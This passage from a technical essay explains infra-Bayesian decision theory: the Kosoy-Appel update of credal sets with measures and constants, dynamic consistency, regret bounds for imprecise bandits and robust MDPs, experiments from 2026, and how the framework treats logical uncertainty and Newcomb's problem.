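Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and an advisor reports how it fell. The advisor is right with probability $r$, whichever way the coin falls, and the agent knows nothing about $r$. Before the report, the probability of heads is one half. If the advisor says heads, it becomes $r$, and if the advisor says tails, it becomes $1-r$. So after either report, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1.

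If a correct bet on the coin wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1, betting on heads while ignoring the advisor has an expected payoff of 0.05. But if the agent updates each distribution separately, the lower expectation of each bet is −1 after either report, so it declines to bet and gets 0 instead of an expected 0.05.

### A measure and a constant

Updating each distribution separately also discards how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose one distribution in the set, $A$, gave the evidence probability 0.5 and another, $B$, gave it 0.01. Bayes' rule rescales both to sum to 1, so the updated distributions no longer show that the evidence was fifty times as likely under $A$ as under $B$.

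The agent could keep this information by leaving out the rescaling. It would set the probability of everything the evidence rules out to zero and leave the other probabilities unchanged, so $A$ would sum to 0.5 and $B$ to 0.01. The results are measures, which are like probability distributions except that they need not sum to 1.

On its own, though, this change makes worst-case choices less sensible. Suppose action $x$ pays 0.1 under $A$ and 1 under $B$, while action $y$ pays 1 under $A$ and 0.9 under $B$. After scaling, $x$ is worth 0.05 under $A$ and 0.01 under $B$, while $y$ is worth 0.5 under $A$ and 0.009 under $B$. The lowest values are 0.01 for $x$ and 0.009 for $y$, so the agent chooses $x$. The choice depends entirely on $B$, which gave the evidence almost no probability.

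The values under $B$ are small only because they leave out what the agent would have earned given other evidence. If its policy would have earned 0.5 on average in that case, the missing amount is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under $A$ and 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 under $B$. Adding these amounts makes $x$ worth 0.3 under $A$ and 0.505 under $B$, and $y$ worth 0.75 under $A$ and 0.504 under $B$. The lowest values are now 0.3 for $x$ and 0.504 for $y$, so the agent chooses $y$.

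Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each distribution in the set with a pair $(m, b)$, where $m$ is a measure and $b$ is a constant. The total of $m$ records how probable the present branch was in advance, and $b$ records what the policy earns in branches that did not occur. If $m(f)$ is the sum of the payoffs $f$ weighted by $m$, the lower expectation under a set $H$ of such pairs is

$$\underline{E}_H[f] = \min_{(m,b) \in H} \bigl(m(f) + b\bigr).$$

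In the urn, the pair for $k$ blue marbles has a measure of 30/90 on red and $k/90$ on blue. The constant is $(60-k)/90$, the probability that the yellow ticket would have paid. The value of the red ticket is then

$$\min_{0 \le k \le 60} \left(\frac{30}{90} + \frac{60-k}{90}\right) = \frac13,$$

with the minimum at $k = 60$, and the value of the blue ticket is

$$\min_{0 \le k \le 60} \left(\frac{k}{90} + \frac{60-k}{90}\right) = \frac23.$$

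These are the values the two plans had before the announcement, so the agent still chooses blue. The pairs have the same effect in the coin example. An agent whose plan is to bet on heads whatever the advisor says still values the bet at 0.05 after hearing the report, because any value of $r$ that makes the bet worse after one report makes it better after the other.

An infradistribution is a closed convex set of such pairs that assigns the value 0 to a payoff that is 0 everywhere, and the value 1 to a payoff that is 1 everywhere. The formal definition also adds every pair that would never lower the minimum, so that two sets that assign the same value to every payoff count as the same hypothesis. Some of the added pairs have measures with negative parts, which are useful in proofs and harmless elsewhere. An ordinary credal set is the special case where, leaving aside the added pairs, every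 measure sums to 1 and has a constant of 0. Kosoy calls these infradistributions crisp. Updating a crisp infradistribution usually produces one that isn't crisp, which is why the theory needs the larger class.

### The general update

Let $L(x)$ be the probability that the agent would make its observation if the true outcome were $x$. For an event that either happens or doesn't, $L$ is 1 where it happens and 0 elsewhere. Let $g(x)$ be what the agent's policy would earn in $x$ without the observation, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent replaces each pair by

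$$(m, b) \;\longmapsto\; \bigl(L m,\; b + m((1-L)g)\bigr),$$

so the part of the measure that the observation rules out becomes part of the constant. It then subtracts the largest amount it can take from every constant without making a lower expectation negative, and rescales. The updated value of a payoff $f$ is

$$\underline{E}_{H|L,g}[f] = \frac{\underline{E}_H[Lf + (1-L)g] - \underline{E}_H[(1-L)g]}{\underline{E}_H[L + (1-L)g] - \underline{E}_H[(1-L)g]}.$$

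The first term in the numerator is the value, before the observation, of a plan that earns $f$ if the observation occurs and $g$ if it doesn't. Nothing else in the formula depends on $f$, so the agent ranks its options after the observation exactly as it ranked the corresponding plans before it. This property is called dynamic consistency. If $H$ is a single probability distribution, $g$ cancels and the formula reduces to $E[Lf]/E[L]$, which is Bayes' rule.

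The denominator takes the place of the probability of the evidence. It is the difference between what the agent could guarantee in advance if everything went perfectly after the observation and what it could guarantee if everything went as badly as possible. In the urn example it is 1, even though the probability of "not yellow" could be as low as 1/3. If the denominator is zero, nothing that happens after the observation can improve the worst case, and the update is undefined, as Bayes' rule is for evidence of probability zero.

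An agent with a prior over several infradistributions updates each of them and multiplies its weight by its denominator. Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to Ellsberg's urn and 1/2 to an urn with exactly 30 marbles of each colour. The denominator for the second urn is the ordinary probability of "not yellow", 2/3. The weights after the announcement are therefore 3/5 for Ellsberg's urn and 2/5 for the other. Without the yellow ticket, the denominator for Ellsberg's urn would be 1/3, and the weights would be 1/3 and 2/3.

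So the updated weights don't measure how likely each hypothesis is. If a hypothesis implies that the agent is doomed whatever it does after the observation, the update removes that hypothesis completely, even if it predicted the observation perfectly. Removing it doesn't harm the agent's decisions.

### Why payoffs affect the update

An agent without the yellow ticket would choose red after the announcement, as it had planned. Its constants are all 0, so before any rescaling the red ticket is worth 1/3 and the blue one 0. The two agents have the same initial beliefs and the same evidence, but they make opposite choices because one of them holds a yellow ticket that can no longer pay.

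Their plans already differed in the same way. The plans are the two preferences in Ellsberg's example, for red over blue and for "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow". A rule that ignored the yellow ticket would have to reverse one of them. The economist Mark Machina made the general point in 1989 that when the value of an outcome depends on what would have happened otherwise, an agent can update consistently only if it considers more than the event it has observed.

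The update also depends on what the agent would have done in the other branches. Kosoy and Appel give an example in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in and has no probabilities for them. *Copy* gives a reward of 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. *Reverse* gives 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads".

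The best policy is always to say "tails". It earns 0.5 in *Copy* and 0.75 in *Reverse*, whereas naming the side that came up earns 1 in *Copy* but only 0.25 in *Reverse*. If the coin lands heads, that branch alone gives no reason to prefer either word, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But saying "tails" after tails contributes a constant 0.5 in *Copy* and 0.25 in *Reverse*. With these constants included, saying "heads" is worth 1 in *Copy* and 0.25 in *Reverse*, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, so the agent says "tails", as planned.

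If the agent's policy had been to say "heads" after tails, which is a mistake, the constants would have been 0 in *Copy* and 0.25 in *Reverse*. The lowest value would then be 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so the agent should now say "heads". The agent's best answer after seeing one side of the coin therefore depends on what it would have said after seeing the other.

### Is the dependence a defect?

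A critic can make the example more awkward by having *Reverse* give a reward of 0.1 for saying "heads" after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" gives a reward of at least 0.1 in either environment, while saying "tails" might give none. The infra-Bayesian agent still says "tails". It accepts a bad result after heads in *Copy* because it does well there after tails, but the coin has already landed heads, so it won't receive the reward for tails.

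The critic's alternative is to update each distribution separately and ignore what would have happened if the agent had observed something else. This position is coherent, and economists have given axioms that lead to it. However, an agent that updates this way will sometimes abandon its own plans, and it might pay somebody to stop it from doing so.

Kosoy answers that one could raise the same complaint against Bayes' rule. Priors are subjective, so one can ask why an agent's beliefs today should depend on its beliefs yesterday. For her, the question is how an agent would want its later self to act if it could decide. An agent that judges by expected payoff under its prior wants a successor that follows Bayes' rule, while an agent that judges by the worst case over a set wants one that follows the infra-Bayesian rule. She adds that guarantees about learning are stated relative to the prior,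 so an algorithm meant to meet them should stay consistent with it.

This answer is convincing when the agent plays many rounds. The coin then lands tails about half the time, and always saying "tails" earns at least 0.5 a round on average, compared with 0.3 for the critic's policy in *Reverse*. The answer is less convincing for a single toss, where nobody will collect the payoff that the constant represents. The same disagreement arises in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a predictor rewards an agent for what it would have done if a coin had landed the other way.

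An infra-Bayesian's updated set is also harder for others to use, because it already contains the agent's own payoffs and plans. Someone with different goals would need the original set and the evidence to do the update again, whereas they could use a Bayesian's updated probabilities as they are.

### The rule of 1993

The consistent update is less new than Kosoy and Appel first believed. Kosoy has since acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, four years after their theorem on maximin preferences. They describe an agent's beliefs by how it ranks its actions. To choose between two actions after an event, the agent asks which it would have preferred in advance if both led to the same fixed outcome whenever the event didn't happen. That fixed outcome corresponds to $g$. Their version doesn't use measures with constants or address learning in an environment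 over many rounds.

The same paper considers a rule that keeps only the distributions under which the evidence was most probable. In the urn, this rule gives the same answer as the infra-Bayesian update for an agent with the yellow ticket. "Not yellow" is most probable if all 60 uncertain marbles are blue. The agent also values every other ticket as if they were all blue, because holding the yellow ticket makes an urn without yellow marbles its worst case. The agreement depends on the yellow ticket paying the maximum of 1. Without that ticket, the worst case for a blue ticket is an urn with no blue marbles, where "not yellow" is least probable.

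### Infradistributions as functionals

Kosoy prefers another description of the same objects. On AXRP, she described probability distributions as gadgets for taking expected values. Replacing a distribution with the rule that assigns each payoff its expected value loses no information. A rule that takes a function, such as a payoff, and returns a number is called a functional. For a probability distribution, the functional is linear, so the value of an average of two payoffs is the average of their values.

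An infradistribution also assigns a value to each payoff, namely its lower expectation. Write $\psi(f)$ for this value. The functional $\psi$ is monotone, meaning that raising a payoff never lowers its value, and it is concave, meaning that

$$\psi\bigl(pf + (1-p)f'\bigr) \;\ge\; p\,\psi(f) + (1-p)\,\psi(f')$$

for any payoffs $f$ and $f'$ and any $p$ between 0 and 1. In the urn, before any announcement, a blue ticket and a yellow ticket each have the value 0. A half share in each pays 1/2 if the marble is blue or yellow, so it has the value 1/3. A linear functional would have to give it 0. Concavity expresses the benefit of hedging, and Kosoy notes that economists use such functionals to describe aversion to risk.

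The two descriptions are equivalent. Every functional that is monotone, concave and suitably continuous, and that gives constant payoffs of 0 and 1 their own values, comes from exactly one infradistribution. To recover the set, take every pair whose value for each payoff is at least the value the functional gives:

$$H = \{(m,b) : m(f) + b \ge \psi(f) \text{ for every payoff } f\}.$$

For example, suppose a ticket on some event is worth 0.3 and a ticket against it is worth 0.55. A probability distribution that gives the event probability $p$ belongs to the set only if $p \ge 0.3$ and $1-p \ge 0.55$, so $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.45. This is the interval in Kosoy's example of a credal set.

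Sets are easier to picture than functionals. A set shows what the agent is uncertain about and which distribution is the worst case for a given policy, and a designer can specify it by listing the properties its members share. Functionals make proofs much shorter. A prior over infradistributions is a weighted average of functionals, and before normalisation, the update replaces $\psi(f)$ with $\psi(Lf + (1-L)g)$. Dynamic consistency is obvious from this formula, but takes some bookkeeping to see with pairs. Using functionals doesn't make the minimum any easier to compute, however.

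### The cost of the constant

For the urn, the agent can compute the constant with one subtraction. In general, to compute it the agent has to know what its policy would earn in every branch that did not occur, under each distribution that might be the worst case.

Suppose the agent will make 30 yes/no observations. There are about a billion possible histories, and the first observation rules out half of them. To calculate the constant exactly, the agent may have to work out what it would have done in more than 500 million histories it will never see. Updating was meant to avoid planning for all of these. An agent that has already evaluated a complete policy has the constants, but it could follow that policy instead of updating.

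The agent will often have to use estimates of the constants, and these must become more accurate over time. If every constant is wrong by at most $\delta$, the action the agent chooses has a guaranteed value within $2\delta$ of the best, measured on the original scale. After 30 observations that were each as likely as a fair coin toss, the measure on the present history sums to about a billionth, so the agent's actions can change the total by no more than that. An error of one millionth in the constants could then outweigh any effect of those actions. Rescaling doesn't help, because it magnifies the errors along with the payoffs. An error that is the same for every pair does no harm, since it changes the value of every action equally.

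For the same reason, the agent can ignore the constant wherever the other branches are worth the same under every distribution in the set. Designers can also avoid the problem by enlarging the set until separate updating is consistent. In the urn, they would let the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" each range independently from 1/3 to 1. An agent with this set prefers red both before and after the announcement and needs no constant. However, the probability of red can now be as low as 1/9, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the marbles are red. Because the set omits this fact, the agent can guarantee only 1/3, half of what the agent with constants gets.

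## What infra-Bayesian agents can be shown to learn

An infra-Bayesian agent that knows which credal set contains the truth can secure that set's best guarantee without learning anything. Usually, though, an agent has many hypotheses and doesn't know which is true. Ingrid, for example, loses to Omega if she starts with too little weight on him, at least until she learns. Determining whether agents like her learn requires a version of regret for credal sets.

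### Regret against the worst case

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) starts from a bandit problem in which each option, or arm, has its own credal set of distributions over outcomes. In every round the agent chooses an arm, the environment picks any distribution from that arm's set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The environment's pick may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent has a class of hypotheses, each assigning a credal set to every arm, and doesn't know which is true.

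Write $h(x)$ for the credal set that the true hypothesis $h$ assigns to arm $x$. Someone who knew $h$ could guarantee an expected reward per round of

$$V_h = \max_x \min_{P \in h(x)} E_P[r].$$

The agent's regret over $T$ rounds is $T\,V_h$ minus its expected total reward. A regret bound must hold however the environment picks from the sets.

Suppose each of two arms pays either 1 or 0. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Arm 2 has the better guarantee, an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round. If the actual probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 in every round, an agent that always chooses arm 2 earns 40 on average over 100 rounds. This equals the guarantee, so its regret against the lower expectation is zero. Its ordinary regret is 30, because arm 1 would have earned 70. If arm 2 paid with probability 0.8 instead, the agent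 would earn 80, and its regret against the lower expectation would be −40.

The lower expectation is a less demanding benchmark than the usual ones, which are the best arm in a stochastic bandit, where each arm has a fixed reward distribution, and the best arm in hindsight in an adversarial bandit, where rewards may change arbitrarily. Kosoy accepts the weaker benchmark in order to assume less about the environment.

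The agent can still benefit from favourable conditions, because several hypotheses can be true at once. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis must earn about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If one of Ingrid's hypotheses describes a kind Omega, who picks questions she would get right, a low-regret algorithm will eventually bet. Without such a hypothesis, low regret doesn't require it to do better than declining.

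### Learnability and traps

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* extends regret and learnability from single distributions to credal sets, calling them infra-regret and infra-Bayes learnability. Roughly, a class of hypotheses is learnable if, as the horizon $T$ grows, some choice of policies makes regret per round tend to zero on every hypothesis in the class. Appel and Kosoy use a slightly stricter definition, which requires regret to grow no faster than $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1. This excludes very slow learning, such as a regret of $T/\ln T$.

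Traps prevent this kind of learning just as they prevent the ordinary kind. A single distribution is also a credal set, so Kosoy's two environments with actions *a* and *b* swapped form a class of two infra-Bayesian hypotheses, and no agent can have low regret on both.

Designers could instead put both environments into one hypothesis. Suppose the agent can again earn 0.6 a round by waiting. In the worst case, trying *a* or *b* earns nothing, and choosing between them with a fair coin earns an expected 0.5, so waiting gives the best guarantee. An agent that waits forever then has zero regret. The class is now learnable because the benchmark has fallen from 1 to 0.6, and the agent behaves exactly like the paranoid Bayesian.

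When a hypothesis is a credal set, an agent can also suffer lasting damage that regret doesn't measure. In the example with two intervals, arm 2 might give a reward of 0.8 until the agent first tries arm 1, and only 0.4 from then on. By trying arm 1, the agent would lose 0.4 a round forever. This loss would not count as regret, because arm 2 would still give the reward the hypothesis guaranteed.

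### Learning about an interval

An agent that knows both intervals has nothing to learn, so suppose it is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. Hypothesis A is the pair of intervals above. Hypothesis B is the same except that arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. The best choice is arm 2 under A, where it pays with probability at least 0.4, and arm 1 under B, where it pays with probability at least 0.6.

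A good strategy is to act on whichever surviving hypothesis has the highest guarantee. The agent therefore plays arm 1 and keeps a running total. If B is true, the total after $n$ rounds should be at least about $0.6n$. The agent abandons B if the total falls more than $2\sqrt{n}$ below $0.6n$. If B is true, the probability of such a shortfall at any given round is below one in a thousand.

If arm 1 pays with probability 0.3, the average shortfall is $0.3n$, which exceeds $2\sqrt{n}$ after about 45 rounds. By then the agent has lost about 4.5 compared with A's guarantee, and it switches to arm 2.

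An adversarial environment could reward arm 1 with probability 0.65 for 1,000 rounds and then drop to 0.3. The agent would take roughly another 420 rounds to notice, but by then its total reward would be about 776, compared with the 568 that A guarantees over the same period. The agent does well as long as arm 1 yields nearly what B guarantees, even if B is false, and it finds out when the yield drops. The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but judges each hypothesis by its worst case.

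### Many arms and linear hypotheses

With infinitely many arms or hypotheses, the agent can't test each one separately, so it needs some structure that lets it generalise. Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The split depends on the weather, the films and the lights, in ways nobody can predict. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown. A hypothesis specifies this total and leaves the split open, and the agent competes with the light settings that keep waiting times lowest under the worst split.

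Her theorem covers hypotheses of this form, where linear equations restrict the expected outcome. The coefficients of the equations depend linearly on $Z$ unknown parameters. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too abruptly with it. Her algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of plausible parameter values and finds the value with the highest guarantee. It plays the corresponding arm until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set considerably, then discards the values that don't fit and repeats. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a term that hardly grows with $T$, the regret is at most

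$$\frac{R}{s}\,Z^2\,W^{5/6}\sqrt{T},$$

where $W$ is the number of equations. $R$ is a kind of condition number, which measures how unevenly the equations stretch different directions. The number $s$ is the sine of an angle, and is small when a credal set only grazes the edge of the space of possible outcomes. Kosoy also proves lower bounds showing that some dependence on both $R$ and $s$ is unavoidable.

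The theorem doesn't cover the two-arm example, because an interval isn't a linear equation. Kosoy reports that simple bandits whose hypotheses are inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. For one family in $D$ dimensions, regret must grow at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$ in the limit where the equations become inequalities. With 21 dimensions the exponent is 0.9, so regret over a million rounds would be about 250,000, ignoring constants. A designer who knows only that some quantity is "at least 0.6" therefore can't rely on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate. The two-arm example has only two hypotheses, so it is small enough to test directly.

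### Estimating and deciding

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any class of hypotheses that assign credal sets to actions. An action can be a whole policy for an episode, so their framework covers episodic reinforcement learning. Their algorithm separates estimating what the environment will do from deciding how to act on the estimate.

The estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the market's odds are the estimate. When the odds lie outside a hypothesis's credal set, the hypothesis places a bet that reliably profits if it is true. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Since no bettor can win more than all the money, the odds can't stay far outside a true hypothesis's set for long.

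The market's predictions can stay close to the true set and still be too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis puts an arm's expected reward at 0.7 or more, the arm actually pays 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is inside the set, so the true hypothesis gives no grounds for betting against it. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimist, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

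To choose an action, the algorithm considers the hypotheses that are hard to distinguish from its estimate and randomises over actions to limit its regret if one of them is true. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much regret remains possible under the best such randomisation. It depends on a number $\varepsilon$, which sets how close to the estimate a hypothesis must be to count as hard to distinguish. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the algorithm's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, the class is not learnable. The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but they are enough to separate learnable classes from unlearnable ones, provided the agent can also estimate well enough.

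For a finite class of hypotheses, the estimator's total error grows only with the logarithm of its size, much as a Bayesian's does. For the linear bandits in the 2024 thesis, the new bound replaces $Z^2$ with $Z$.

Appel and Kosoy also apply the method to robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a credal set for the next state and reward. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of length $H$, regret is at most of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. But after adjusting for the different scaling of rewards and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 50 million episodes for 10 states and 5 actions.

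### Predicting sets of labels

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) removes rewards and probabilities to study how an agent learns what a hypothesis leaves undetermined. In each round, the learner sees an instance, predicts a set of labels and then sees one label. For example, a messaging app might predict which emojis could follow a conversation. The prediction is correct if it includes the label that appears and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. A learner that always predicts every label will always include the one that appears, but it makes a mistake whenever the true hypothesis rules out a label.

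Depending on the class of hypotheses, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over $N$ rounds either stays constant as $N$ grows, grows as $\sqrt{N}$ up to logarithmic factors, or equals $N$. The $\sqrt{N}$ case does not occur in ordinary online learning.

One of Kosoy's examples shows where the middle case comes from. Instances are whole numbers and labels are 0 or 1. Hypothesis $k$ requires the label 1 for the number $k$ and allows either label for every other number. Suppose the number 5 keeps coming up, always with the label 1. A learner that keeps predicting "0 or 1" makes a mistake every time if $k = 5$, but if it predicts "1 only" and $k$ is some other number, the next label may be 0.

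Over 10,000 rounds, the learner can predict "0 or 1" the first 100 times it sees a number, and "1 only" after that unless a 0 has appeared. It makes at most 100 mistakes on the true $k$. On other numbers it makes at most 99, since each such mistake requires 100 earlier appearances of the same number. Waiting longer would raise the limit for $k$, and waiting less would raise the limit for the other numbers.

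Ambiguity also makes finite classes harder to learn. With a thousand hypotheses, an ordinary learner makes at most about 10 mistakes, but one with ambiguous hypotheses may make 999. This is partly because the learner may never find out that a prediction was too broad. Kosoy proves an exact correspondence with "apple tasting", a problem where the learner finds out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. Similarly, the agent in the advisor game finds out whether advice was right only by following it.

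The results require that some hypothesis in the class allows every label that appears. This is a weak form of realizability suited to hypotheses that allow sets of labels, because the hypothesis doesn't have to predict which allowed label will appear. Kosoy leaves the non-realizable case open and reports that early attempts suggest the classical methods don't extend to it.

### Other theories of hostile environments

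When there are few arms, adversarial bandit algorithms already do what the infra-Bayesian ones do. They earn nearly as much as the best single arm in hindsight, which earns at least as much as the arm with the best guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, use this to handle any robust bandit with finitely many arms, even if the agent doesn't know the hypotheses.

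When there are very many arms, adversarial algorithms work well only if the reward depends on the arm in some regular way. The traffic example may not meet this condition, because drivers might suddenly change their route when a red light exceeds a certain length. The infra-Bayesian theorem allows such jumps, since it only requires the credal sets to vary regularly. The difference is larger in reinforcement learning. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes where regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. This result does not apply when regret is measured against the worst-case guarantee instead.

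Robust Markov decision processes are an older idea, and most researchers who study them already choose policies by the worst case. According to Appel and Kosoy, that work usually assumes that each credal set is a ball around a known kind of centre, such as the behaviour of a simulator, and that the agent trains at the centre. A robot might learn in simulation and allow for small errors when it moves to a real factory. The infra-Bayesian agent has to learn the sets themselves, from an environment that may already be exploiting them. Some earlier work also studies this problem, including the source of the $T^{2/3}$ bound, which treats the environment as an opponent in a game.

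For repeated zero-sum games, the 2024 thesis shows that if the possible payoff tables are sufficiently distinct, regret grows as $\ln T$, rather than the $\sqrt{T}$ that adversarial algorithms guarantee. However, the bound includes a factor equal to the number of pairs of moves raised to the power 17/3. This factor is about 255,000 when each player has three moves, so the better rate would matter only in extremely long games.

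### The cost of computing the best guarantee

The bounds from 2024 and 2025 count rounds and ignore how long the agent takes to think in each one. This is an awkward omission in a theory whose purpose is to help agents with limited computation. Kosoy and Pathak address it for one kind of linear bandit, where the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball. Their agent summarises what it knows in an ellipsoid, plays optimistically, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the average outcome falls too far outside it. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, and its computing time is polynomial in $T$ and the size of the problem. (The paper credits GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with improving the rate from $T^{2/3}$.)

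Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. This is a serious restriction because a finite list of outcomes is the most natural case for a credal set. Even an agent that knows the true hypothesis may be unable to find the arm with the best guarantee in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard. These results concern the hardest instances as problems grow, so they don't rule out solving small problems or finding good approximations.

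### The experiments of 2026

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores each infradistribution as a finite list of measures, each paired with a constant, updates the list by the infra-Bayesian rule, and picks the policy with the best worst case. To test the agent, they gave it a single distribution in each of four ordinary bandits, and its choices exactly matched a Bayesian agent's.

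Aryal and colleagues then used the two arms with probability intervals from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2. Each Bayesian agent began certain of one of the four combinations of interval endpoints. Only one combination, 0.7 and 0.4, makes arm 1 the better choice. The infra-Bayesian agent's ordinary regret is at most 0.3 a round, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian committed to arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 a round, when they are 0.3 and 0.8. But these Bayesian agents have very poor priors, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The experiment therefore shows that a bad prior can increase regret, but not that a sensible Bayesian would do worse than the infra-Bayesian agent.

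Another test was Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts \$10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing \$1. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent made the best choice at every accuracy tested. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it evaluates whole policies, and taking a worst case over several distributions played no part.

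The most informative experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't. The reported figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of that loss per pull. Regret is measured against the best policy for the actual world.

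| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it. With the wrong prior, the agent's catastrophe rate was 64.5%, so random exploration didn't make up for the bad prior.

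The infra-Bayesian agent is much safer than a Bayesian agent that is badly wrong about the risk, but no safer than one that is right. Aryal and colleagues report that where nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent plays the worse arm almost every time, and its median regret is 99 times the Bayesian's.

The comparison still favours the infra-Bayesian agent in some ways. A pull of the risky arm loses about 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian who knows which arm yields a reward more often should therefore avoid the risky arm if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. One who started at 50% would have been cautious too. The designers also gave the infra-Bayesian agent a set of worlds that included the exact danger it would face. Without the risky worlds in that set, it would have chosen the higher-yielding arm and suffered the same catastrophes.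 A stronger test would omit the true environment from every agent's hypotheses and add adversarial bandit algorithms and robust reinforcement learning to the comparison.

Aryal and colleagues report that their agent's regret still grows linearly. This is compatible with the $\sqrt{T}$ theorems, because they measured ordinary regret, while the theorems bound regret against the lower expectation. In the interval bandit, the agent can incur 0.3 ordinary regret every round forever and still have no regret against the lower expectation. Their code handles only finite sets of outcomes, small classes of hypotheses and problems without states, so the experiments are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a large environment.

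The risky arm isn't a trap in Kosoy's sense either. Pulling it loses the agent 1,000 once, and the same arms are available in the next round. The theorems' settings also have no traps, because a bandit's credal sets are the same in every round and the decision processes restart after every episode. An agent needs help, such as delegation, when one action can permanently lower what it can guarantee, but none of these theorems includes an advisor.

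## How infra-Bayesianism treats logical uncertainty

The learning theorems are about unknown rewards and outcomes, not proofs or computations. But Kosoy said on AXRP in 2021 that having an environment too complicated to describe exactly is "in some sense the problem of logical uncertainty", phrased differently, because both problems come from an agent's limited computing power. She was more cautious when she talked to Filan again in 2022, saying that infra-Bayesianism addresses logical uncertainty to some extent and does better if the agent also has a computer to experiment with.

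The cautious infra-Bayesian treatment of logical uncertainty is easier to defend. A Bayesian whose beliefs cover arithmetic has to assign probability 0 or 1 to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. An infra-Bayesian can use the set of all distributions over the ten possible digits. This set includes the true distribution, which assigns probability 1 to the correct digit, so the basic guarantee holds and the agent isn't certain of anything false. Similarly, if $A$ implies $B$ but the agent hasn't found the proof, its set can include distributions under which $A$ is true and $B$ is false.

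This avoids overclaiming but is not very useful. Suppose somebody offers the agent a bet that pays 20 if the digit isn't a 7 and loses 1 if it is. Most people would accept, since about one digit in ten is a 7. The agent declines, because its set includes a distribution that assigns probability 1 to a 7, which makes the lower expectation of the bet −1. If the designers narrow the set so that the probability of a 7 lies between 0.05 and 0.15, the lower expectation rises to 16.85 and the agent accepts. But the true probability is 0 or 1, and neither is in the interval, so the guarantee no longer applies.

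Long sequences of digits are easier to handle. The hypothesis "in the long run, one digit in ten is a 7" corresponds to the set of distributions that give probability 1 to sequences with that frequency. Nobody has proved that the digits of π have this frequency, but the digits computed so far fit it well. If they do have it, the set includes the distribution that gives probability 1 to the actual digits. An agent that takes the bet on every digit is then guaranteed a long-run average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1 = 17.9 per bet. However, somebody who offered the agent the bet only on 7s would still win every time.

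A credal set can express a regularity in the results of many computations, but infra-Bayesianism has no rule for assigning a useful probability to a single unproved statement. Logical induction tries to provide such a rule.

### Newcomb's problem

Kosoy regards predictors as a special case of an environment the agent can't describe. Her standard example is Newcomb's problem, which involves a predictor called Omega that is always right. An open box contains \$1,000. A closed box contains \$1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only the closed box, and nothing if Omega predicted that it would take both. An agent that takes only the closed box therefore gets \$1,000,000, while one that takes both gets \$1,000. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, still recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the open box adds \$1,000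 whatever the closed box contains.

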